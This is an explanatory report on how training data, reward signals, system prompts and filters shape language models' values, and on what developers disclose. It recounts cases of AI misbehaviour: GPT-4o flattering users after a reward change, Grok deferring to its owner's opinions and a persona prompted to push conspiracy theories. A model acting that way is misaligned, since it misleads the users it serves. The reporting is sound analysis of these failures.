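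Low contrast therefore partly explains why ordinary preference data changes a model so little, but high contrast alone does not guarantee a change. Contrast also may well help explain why Ali and colleagues obtained distinct models by fine-tuning on ratings from different groups, since the rated answers about gender ranged from empathetic to openly patriarchal and gave the groups much to disagree about. But the two findings also conflict less than they seem to. The gaps between the group-trained models were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Bhatia and colleagues treat much larger shifts as minimal. The two studies measured different things, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

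To test this directly, researchers could have two groups rate answers to the same prompts twice, once with pairs that differ only in style and once with pairs that take opposite positions. They could then train a model on each set. Until someone runs this test, the contrast explanation for Ali and colleagues' result is plausible but unproven.

Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini models with and without the later stages of training also suggests that early stages have the most influence, though the researchers credit pretraining (the training that produces the base model) and SFT together. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the base model also influences the reward. They had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a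 reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom". The same developer trained both on the same preference data.

In ten leading reward models, the pattern held for whole groups of words. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but closing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A project as large as InstructGPT can reach that number, but many smaller projects will not.

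The controlled training makes this some of the best evidence available that identical ratings can produce different rewards, although one-word answers are an artificial test and two word groups capture only a narrow view of anyone's values. The annotators' choices determine the reward only for the answers they compared, and the reward model has to generalise to all others from what its base model already learned. The base model therefore affects the final result through both the starting model and the reward.

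No single training stage determines a model's values in general. A stage changes a trait if its data contains examples that differ in that trait and later stages do not undo the change. The Starling chat model kept Mistral's ranking of countries, apparently because nothing in its later training was about ranking countries. The SFT data that Bhatia and colleagues used did include immigration, and the models' stances on it changed quickly. A developer who discloses only the annotators' backgrounds therefore leaves out much of the information needed to judge how much those backgrounds matter.

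### Judgments from another developer's model

Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human ratings. The other three learned from preference judgments made by GPT-4. The developers of Tülu and Zephyr used UltraFeedback, which is public, so outsiders can read every judgment. But to find out whose preferences those judgments reflect, they would need to know who rated answers for GPT-4 and what instructions those raters followed, and OpenAI has not published that. A developer that uses AI feedback can therefore document its own work completely and still be unable to say whose preferences its model learned.

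Models also pick up stances from the example answers they are trained on. Bhatia and colleagues trained models on WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and on Alpaca, which contains machine-generated examples. They classified 72.3% of the sampled WildChat answers on contested topics as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers as supportive. The models took on the stance of their data. The researchers suspect that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides. If so, a decision OpenAI made for its own product also shaped models from other developers, who may have wanted only examples of how to follow instructions.

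AI feedback can also hide disagreement. When many annotators judge similar pairs of answers, their choices will divide roughly as the group does, so if 70% prefer A, the fitted difference in reward will stay near 0.85. A model that gives the same verdict every time will label every pair A, as a majority vote would. The developer could reduce this effect by recording how confident the judge is, or by using several judges with different instructions, though several judges help less if they were all trained on similar data.

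AI feedback has one advantage for outsiders, who can give the same judge the same instructions and repeat the comparison in Nigerian English. They could hardly do this with contractors who have since left. They also need the same version of the judge to still be available.

### Rewards checked by programs

Some rewards come from programs rather than from people or models. A program can check whether a mathematics answer is correct or whether code runs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that DPO can learn only from preference data, while methods such as PPO can use any reward, including the results of these checks.

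When a program checks the answers, no annotator's taste affects the score, but people still choose the problems and the language in which to write them. A program that marks 12 as correct will do so for every user, but the model first has to understand the question. Yang tested problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, and found that accuracy fell by 3.09 percentage points when the problems were in African American English. Misspelled or translated versions of the same problems lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. If all the training problems are in standard English, a model can earn full marks without learning to understand them in African American English.

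## Instructions, filters and updates added after training

A system card usually describes a model, but people use a product built around that model. The product adds instructions, checks and settings that companies can change without retraining the model. Few products have their own documentation. Among AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use came with their own system cards, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

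### What the product adds to the model

| Part of the product | What it receives | What it can change | What a user can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt | Rules and facts that the developer writes | Content, tone and refusals in every conversation | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
| Deployer's instructions | Rules for one service | Topics, audience and point of view | Nothing, unless the deployer publishes them |
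| Personalisation and memory | The user's settings and details from earlier conversations | Later answers to that user | The settings, but not the full text the model receives |
| Content filter | The request, the answer or both | Whether the answer appears | A refusal, often without a reason |
| Routing | The request | Which model answers | Sometimes the model's name |
| Update | A new model or setting from the developer | Potentially every answer | A release note, if the developer writes one |

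The developer's system prompt often supplies facts as well as rules. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two Claude models for almost three weeks. Claude's training data ends before the suspension, so Anthropic described it in a notice in the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the notice in August. It instructs Claude to confirm the suspension if asked and to discuss the export controls without offering personal opinions. A user who asks about the suspension may therefore get an answer based on Anthropic's own account.

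Deployers add their own instructions to the developer's. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each organisation sees only the instructions it wrote itself. If a museum's AI guide starts talking down to some visitors, the museum may be unable to tell whether the cause is its own text, the developer's text or a conflict between them. Asking the model isn't reliable, because some companies instruct their models to keep the instructions secret. Microsoft's platform for businesses that use OpenAI's models has suggested wording for this.

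Personalisation adds text about the user. Users may fill in a form about their interests and preferred style, and a memory feature can carry over details from earlier conversations. A user who once mentioned going to a mosque might get a different answer to the question about polygamy, even if they haven't mentioned religion in the current conversation.

A content filter is usually a separate program, often a smaller model, that can block a request or an answer. The user may then see a refusal that the language model did not write. Many filters learn from labelled examples, so they may make more mistakes on cases where annotators disagree, as Muhumuza and colleagues' hate-speech classifiers did. A user whose harmless request is refused cannot easily tell whether the filter made a mistake or the model itself refused.

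Some products route each request to one of several models, for example to save money on easy questions. GPT-5 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Instant in Guo and Wolfe's test, so a product that switches between them would probably follow the Model Spec more often on some requests than on others. A deployer with users in Lagos would want to know whether questions in Nigerian English reach the same model as questions in American English.

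Ryan and colleagues tested models directly, without the prompts, filters and routing of a consumer product. The dialect effects they measured may therefore be larger or smaller for users of such a product.

### A sentence about the user

Deployers sometimes tell a model who it is talking to, such as a child or a nurse. Neumann and colleagues tested whether information about a user affects a model differently in the system prompt than in the user's message. They used six commercial models from 2024 and 50 descriptions of people, covering race, religion, politics, health, trade union membership, and sex and sexuality.

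In the first experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each group for each of the 50 kinds of user. A separate program scored the texts for negative sentiment. For each group described, the researchers took the highest score it received with any user and subtracted the lowest:

B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij

Here s_ij is the negative sentiment in the model's description of group j to a user from group i. B_j is zero if the model describes group j equally negatively to all users. The researchers averaged B_j over all the groups and compared the two placements. A positive number in the table means that descriptions varied more from user to user when the information was in the system prompt.

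| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Neumann and colleagues write that system prompts produced more bias than user messages in all the models, but GPT-4o mini is an exception in their figures. The difference was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model described centrists as people who preserve inequality while claiming to be moderate. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model described centrists as lacking courage. When users identified themselves in their own messages, the model gave the socialist and the nationalist similar, neutral descriptions.

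The researchers attribute the difference to where the information appeared, but the wording also differed. The user's message contained only a statement such as "I am a socialist", while the system prompt identified the user and added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows this instruction will slant its answers towards the user's supposed views wherever the instruction appears. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers would have had to put the same words in both places. The study is good evidence that a short instruction about the audience can change what people read about each other, but much weaker evidence that position alone does so.

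In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ, by priority in each of 40 scenarios. The researchers used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one, to compare each ranking with the one the model gave without information about the user. Explicit statements of the user's identity changed the rankings more when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message, for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hints about the user's tastes, habits and values, which resemble what a memory feature might store, changed the rankings more than explicit statements did.

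In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when a user wrote in their message that they were Black. When this information was in the system prompt instead, the model swapped B and C and answered in an imitation of African American English. This swap gives a τ of 0.67 between the two rankings. The stated identity was the user's, not the patients', so the experiment does not show that a group received fewer organs or less money. But imitating someone's dialect without being asked could be a problem in itself, since it may make speakers of that dialect trust the model less.

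Neumann and colleagues also told the models not to refuse any question. This made the answers easier to compare, but it meant they could not measure whether the models refuse some users more often than others.

### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was overly agreeable, a tendency AI researchers call *sycophancy*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

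OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers. How these signals are weighted affects the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

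In a made-up example, a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the candid answer wins by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

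The tests before release gave little warning. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test comparing a small number of ChatGPT users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against a few people's impressions, and it released the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

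By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A system prompt can thus quickly reduce the harm from a fault that came from training. Anyone studying the model during this period would have seen its behaviour change twice in a few days.

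OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that it had included too little in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models, explain the known limitations of each update, and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to stop a release. These were sensible promises, but a company can list only the limitations it has noticed. In April 2025, the most useful disclosure would probably have been that a new reward signal came from users' approval, because an outside researcher could have guessed from that what to test.

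The choice of signal also matters for users in different countries. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit every culture. It did not break down the thumbs data or the A/B test by language or country. If people in one country press the buttons more often than others, a shared reward signal will give their tastes more weight.

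### Goblins and word limits

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The system prompt for this personality called for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, a reward signal designed to encourage the personality tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

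The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to responses for people who had not chosen Nerdy. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks that supervised fine-tuning then reinforced the habit, because the example answers included some of the model's own that mentioned goblins.

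OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned them even more often than its predecessor had without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding product. Mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt, which is good evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy, although the account doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward to check this.

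Goblins are mostly harmless, but the same process could spread more harmful behavior. For example, a developer might reward a personality for deferring to its users' customs, intending this only for people who choose that personality, and find that the model defers to everyone. The documentation for the default product would therefore have to mention rewards for optional features too.

Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, got worse in spring 2026 for reasons unrelated to retraining. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes.

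| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned for less time by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| The system prompt limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the product. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to find, so Anthropic's choice of default effectively decided the setting for them. The third change set limits of 25 words between certain steps and 100 words for most final answers. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran more evaluations, one of which showed that the length limits had lowered scores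 by 3% for both Claude models tested.

A drop of 3% on one evaluation is modest, and Anthropic did not say which evaluation it was. It matters more that Anthropic's API, through which other companies use the models directly, was unaffected, because an auditor who tested Claude through the API in April would have missed the problems that Claude Code users were rightly complaining about. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, but did not say whether these would cover requests in languages other than English.

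OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts of their own mistakes, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. But their admissions that internal tests missed the problems are more credible than most company statements because they are embarrassing. In all three cases, complaints or reports from users helped to expose the fault. Such reports work best for faults that many people notice and can describe in a language the company's staff read, so a slight decline in the quality of answers in Bengali could last much longer.

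### Which instructions developers publish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared eight developers in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and listed two, Anthropic and xAI, as publishing system prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not publish them for their most advanced systems. In an earlier edition, the institute noted that whoever hosts an open-weight model can choose its system prompt, but that Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose the prompts of their own hosted services.

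How much is hidden depends on the product. A comparison by AI World found that OpenAI and Anthropic load many tool instructions into a chat by default, while Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Alibaba's Qwen Plus have very short system prompts. The system prompt for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had the highest share of guidance on behaviour.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates Anthropic the most transparent company in the industry on system prompts and behaviour specifications. Even so, Anthropic publishes only some of the instructions Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used with web search turned on. The published updates also do not apply to the API, where deployers write their own instructions.

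Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found further gaps. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for its Claude Code and Cowork products. When he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation, the model described rules that are not in the published prompt and attributed them to separate blocks of text for tools, memory and other features. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's admission that other versions exist.

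The published part of the prompt is still useful. In one example, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude should recognise the video game character Sonic, decline to draw him and offer something original, such as a skateboarding axolotl. Willison typed in the parent's request and got almost exactly that reply, including the axolotl. A parent who got this refusal could learn from the prompt that Anthropic intended it and that it came from an instruction rather than a fault in training.

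Anthropic keeps dated versions of its prompts, so readers can also see which rules it removes. Willison turned the versions into a searchable history and had an OpenAI model summarise the changes. According to that summary, the prompt for Fable 5.1 dropped rules meant to discourage emotional dependence, such as a rule against inviting users to continue a conversation. Claude may not behave differently without these rules, since training may have made them unnecessary, but researchers can test whether it does.

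xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after an incident in May 2025. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the company said that someone had changed the prompt of its bot on the social network X without authorisation and had bypassed the usual review. The published record proved useful that July. When people asked Grok what it thought about something, it sometimes searched for the opinions of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, and aligned its answer with them. xAI changed the prompt to require independent analysis, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact change.

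In another incident that month, xAI partly blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a line in the system prompt that told it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found no such line in the same history of published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that prompts for some of Grok's personas also became public only because its website exposed them. One of them instructed the model to convince users of conspiracy theories.

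It is unclear whether xAI's record is current. In April 2026, Willison (2026) wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that publishes its chat systems' prompts. But xAI lists a public collection of Grok prompts on GitHub. Willison may have overlooked it or considered it too incomplete to count.

OpenAI's practice varies by product. It does not publish ChatGPT's full system prompt, but Codex stores its instructions in a file on the user's computer. OpenAI has also published a command that removes the lines about goblins from those instructions. With Claude, a teacher can read some of the instructions for the chat product, but a programmer cannot read those for Claude Code.

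## What developers disclose today

The fullest public accounts of how a company aligned a language model date from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis drew mostly on OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Anthropic's papers on the work that led to Claude, and Meta's Llama 2 paper. Documents for newer models focus on test results, new capabilities and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour.

### Ten questions about six model families

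Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents were mainly papers, technical reports and model or system cards, and the latest was for GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Question | What the documents disclose |
|---|---|
| Which objectives should the model meet? | All six families name some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness |
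| Who decided on them? | OpenAI and Anthropic discussed this in 2022; nothing for Llama, Gemma or Qwen |
| Which objective wins when two conflict? | Instructions to annotators for InstructGPT and Llama 2; nothing for Gemma or Qwen |
| How do annotators give feedback? | All six mention comparing or ranking answers, in varying detail |
| How does the developer hire, select and prepare annotators? | Details for early GPT, Claude and Llama models; nothing for Gemma or Qwen |
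| Where do the prompts come from? | Clear for early GPT, Claude and Llama models; nothing for Gemma |
| Does the developer filter the preference data? | Some rules for GPT, Claude and Llama; nothing for Gemini, Gemma or Qwen |
| How much preference data is there? | About 160,000 comparisons for early Claude and 1.4 million for Llama 2; nothing for Gemini or Gemma |
| How does the developer train on the data? | Mostly clear for early models; the newest GPT and Claude documents don't explain how the companies use human judgments |
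| Is the data public? | Only the comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 work |

Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 to 4, where 0 meant no information, 1 or 2 meant limited and vague information, 3 meant a mostly complete answer with a few unclear points, and 4 meant an answer that met the standards of open science. Only GPT, Claude and Llama had high-quality information for their early versions. For later versions of all three, the information became much less detailed or stopped.

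In its 2022 research, Anthropic reported that all its annotators were based in the United States and that 68% were White. In 2023, it said it had added some feedback in languages other than English for Claude 2, but not how much or in which languages. In 2024, it said it had worked on Claude 3 with several companies that engage and manage data workers. A hospital choosing a model for Bengali-speaking patients could learn more about the annotators behind the 2022 research than about those behind the product it would buy.

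The early documents also contain details that no test of the finished model would reveal. Meta told the annotators who wrote example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, whereas OpenAI had put helpfulness first for InstructGPT's training data. This gives a reader of both papers at least one plausible explanation when one model refuses a request that the other answers.

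The grades are one person's judgment. A low grade means only that Chalkidis did not find the information in these documents, and the company may have published it elsewhere. For example, Chalkidis found nothing from OpenAI on conflicts between objectives after InstructGPT, although OpenAI's Model Spec has ranked its instructions since May 2024. The survey is therefore more reliable on annotators, prompts and data than on objectives, because behaviour specifications hardly cover the first three.

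Chalkidis last updated the survey in September 2025. Since then, OpenAI has described how its staff write and approve the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a new constitution and outlined how it uses the text in training. These documents would probably earn the companies better grades on the first three questions, and Anthropic's would also help its grade a little on how it trains on its data. OpenAI also disclosed a reward signal and a data filter in its account of the goblins, though only after something had gone wrong. None of these disclosures covers who rated the answers, how the companies chose the prompts or how much preference data they used.

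### Why the detail disappeared

Chalkidis accepts that companies may be protecting a competitive advantage, but considers three other reasons more important. Developers have turned to reasoning, images and tool use, so their reports cover those. They may also have had little new to report about human feedback, because they kept the same basic method and changed only the dataset size or the training algorithm. Finally, they increasingly train on text and judgments from models. Meta, for instance, wrote that models generated most of the post-training data for Llama 3.

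The last two reasons explain less than they seem to. A company that still used its 2022 method could have said so in a sentence, and a new dataset may come from new annotators even if the method is unchanged. A developer that uses AI feedback has less of a workforce to describe, but it still has to choose a judge and write its instructions. Publishing these details would take less space than describing how 40 contractors were hired.

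Later evidence suggests that secrecy matters more than Chalkidis assumed. On 27 of the 100 points in a transparency index, Anthropic told the researchers compiling it that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google cited trade secrets and the risk that attackers could use details of its training data to poison that data. Those points covered far more than alignment, so the answers don't prove that secrecy explains the missing annotators. But the companies gave these reasons themselves, whereas Chalkidis had to infer motives from what the documents left out.

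### A score out of 100

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many purposes. The index covers more companies than Chalkidis did, but alignment is only a small part of it. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects.

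The researchers scored each company on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond with corrections or new information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

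The average final score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that submitted their own reports averaged about 54, compared with 25 for the rest. Some of this gap reflects willingness to report, since a company can use its report to publish facts that outsiders could not have found. The researchers disclose that the research centre housing the index has partnerships with companies including Google and IBM, and say these did not affect the scores.

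About 20 of the 100 indicators, by a generous count, concern alignment decisions. Wan and colleagues give results for several of these but do not score them as a group. In the table, "safeguards" are measures developers add in post-training to reduce risks, such as training the model to refuse certain requests.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
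| Which safeguards it added in post-training | 8 |
| Which abilities it aimed to improve in post-training | 7 |
| The stages of training and the objective of each | Roughly half |
| Which risk each safeguard addresses | 5 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| The mix of languages in the training data | 1 or 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its tests of the safeguards | 0 |

The published scores imply that only IBM, and possibly Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the languages in their training data. Only five companies earned any of the five points for properties of their data, and all five earned one for disclosing its size. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned no others. IBM earned all five points, and Writer earned two, the second of which may have been for languages. For a deployer with users in many countries, this may be the most useful fact in the index, though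 the indicator covers all training data and not just post-training data.

Two groups of indicators show what companies prefer to disclose. Twelve cover where the training data came from, including the main sources of newly written human data, the writers' instructions, pay and location, and the sources and purpose of model-generated data. The other four cover intended behaviour: what the model may and may not do, the style of its answers, its system prompt, and whether users can see its intermediate reasoning.

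| Company | Open weights | Data sources (of 12) | Intended behaviour (of 4) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12 | 4 | 95 |
| Writer | No | 7 | 2 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 11 | 4 | 66 |
| Anthropic | No | 3 | 4 | 46 |
| Google | No | 4 | 3 | 41 |
| Amazon | No | 2 | 3 | 39 |
| OpenAI | No | 1 | 3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Meta | Yes | 4 | 3 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Yes | 2 | 2 | 26 |
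| Mistral | No | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | No | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| xAI | No | 0 | 3 | 14 |

Companies disclose what they want their models to do far more readily than who or what trained the models to do it. On average, companies earned 67% of the points for intended behaviour but only 31% of those for data sources. The data-source indicators also cover web text and licensed material, so they only roughly measure openness about alignment, but Chalkidis found much the same pattern in a different set of documents.

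The indicators cover annotators' location, pay and instructions, but not their languages or backgrounds, how often they agreed, or how the developer combined their judgments. A company could earn all 100 points without disclosing whether any speaker of Nigerian English had rated an answer.

### Behind the fall from 58 to 40

The average score in the previous edition, from May 2024, was 58, but both the companies and the questions changed between editions. Even so, the fall is often cited as evidence that AI companies are growing more secretive. For example, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) describes it as a decline in overall disclosure in a summary of Stanford's latest AI Index.

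Going by the published scores, the nine companies that appeared in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and about 49 in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged roughly 21.5.

| Reason for the change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Five companies from 2024, with above-average scores, dropped out | About −3 points |
| The nine returning companies scored lower | About −6 points |
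| Four newly scored companies pulled the average down | About −8 points |

New companies account for about half of the fall, and only about a third comes from lower scores at companies that researchers had scored before. Much of that third comes from Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points after its flagship changed from an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, to a closed one, Medium 3. The other eight returning companies lost only about 2 points on average.

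The companies also faced stricter criteria in 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified and 9 were unchanged. In 2024, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically aimed for in post-training. IBM and Writer still gained 31 and 16 points, so lower scores were not inevitable, but we can't tell from the totals how much the other companies' practices changed.

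Some companies did withdraw information, and their individual records are much better evidence of this than the average score. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Its report on Llama 2 had listed categories of risky behaviour, from help with crime to unqualified medical advice, but for Llama 4 Meta published neither a comparable list nor a technical report. It also stopped disclosing the stages of training, their objectives and the instructions for creating data. OpenAI's score fell from 49 to 35, partly because it revealed less about how it enforces its rules for users.

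The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company serving businesses. The second explanation is hard to accept, because three of the four companies most open about their data sources mainly serve businesses.

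There does not seem to be a 2026 edition yet. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented the 2025 results as current and advised care in comparing them with those of 2024. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the paper reporting the 2025 results. The 2025 scores describe models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced. A buyer should check the documents for the current model before relying on a company's rank.

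### Open weights and open recipes

The five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but scores within the open group varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, averaged about 30. Writer, which kept its weights closed, scored 72. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen and train it further, but Chalkidis found no information on who chose its objectives or how Alibaba selected its annotators. OpenAI never released InstructGPT's weights, but it published the annotators' instructions in full.

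To let others reproduce its alignment, a developer must also publish a *recipe*: the data, code, settings and order of steps. Few developers do. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code that others could use to train and run its model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source AI.

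IBM's score of 95 does not mean that its data is public. A company earns one point if any third party has direct access to the data and another if it describes the data well enough for others to recreate it. It can earn both without letting the public download anything. IBM did disclose what it spent, which almost no other company has done. It put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments.

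The most complete recipes come from developers that do not depend on selling access to a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released Tülu 3 with its SFT data and intermediate versions, and takes a similar approach with its Olmo models. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Neither Chalkidis nor Wan and colleagues graded these projects. Chalkidis concentrated on a few leading companies, and Wan and colleagues' index excludes developers that are not companies, so their results describe commercial practice rather than the most a developer can publish.

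A researcher with a full recipe can measure how well a model understands Nigerian English before and after each stage, which Ryan and colleagues could not do with Llama 2 Chat. The researcher can also remove one source of examples, repeat the training and see whether a gap between dialects shrinks. Most deployers lack the computing power and expertise for this, but one team can do it and publish the result for everyone else.

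As of 2026, Lambert had not found any open model released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Separate projects have released parts of this. Anthropic published about 160,000 human comparisons from its 2022 research, along with the annotators' demographics and excerpts from their instructions, but not the weights of the models it trained on them. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 Chat but none of its 1.4 million comparisons. Tülu 2 came with open weights and public preference data, but GPT-4 made the judgments instead of humans.

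Restrictive contracts and cost give open projects good reasons to do without human ratings. Researchers can therefore study the effects of example answers and AI feedback in the open, but the effect of choosing one group of human annotators over another is studied mostly in small experiments, such as the one by Ali and colleagues, and inside companies that keep their data private.

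## What laws and public buyers require

A developer that tells the public nothing about its annotators may still have to describe its training to a regulator or a government customer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them. A White House memorandum of December 2025 requires US federal agencies to request certain documents when they buy a language model. Neither the Act nor the memorandum gives the public a right to know who rated a model's answers.

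### What the AI Act makes developers document

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a developer must document for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XII lists what it must document for deployers, which the Act calls downstream providers. Under Article 53, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, developers must give authorities the Annex XI documentation on request and make the Annex XII documentation available to companies that intend to build on the model.

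A voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into practical steps. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) combines the two annexes in a Model Documentation Form, which marks who should receive each item. The table shows the items most closely related to alignment.

| Item in the form | Recommended length | Authorities | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
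| Stages of training, key design choices and what the model is optimised for | 400 words | Yes | No |
| How and why the developer made the key choices | 200 words | Yes | No |
| How the developer obtained, selected and annotated the data | 300 words | Yes | No |
| Scope of the data, such as its languages and regions | 200 words | Yes | No |
| Measures to address biases in the data | 200 words | Yes | No |
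| Cleaning and processing of the data | 300 words | Yes | Yes |
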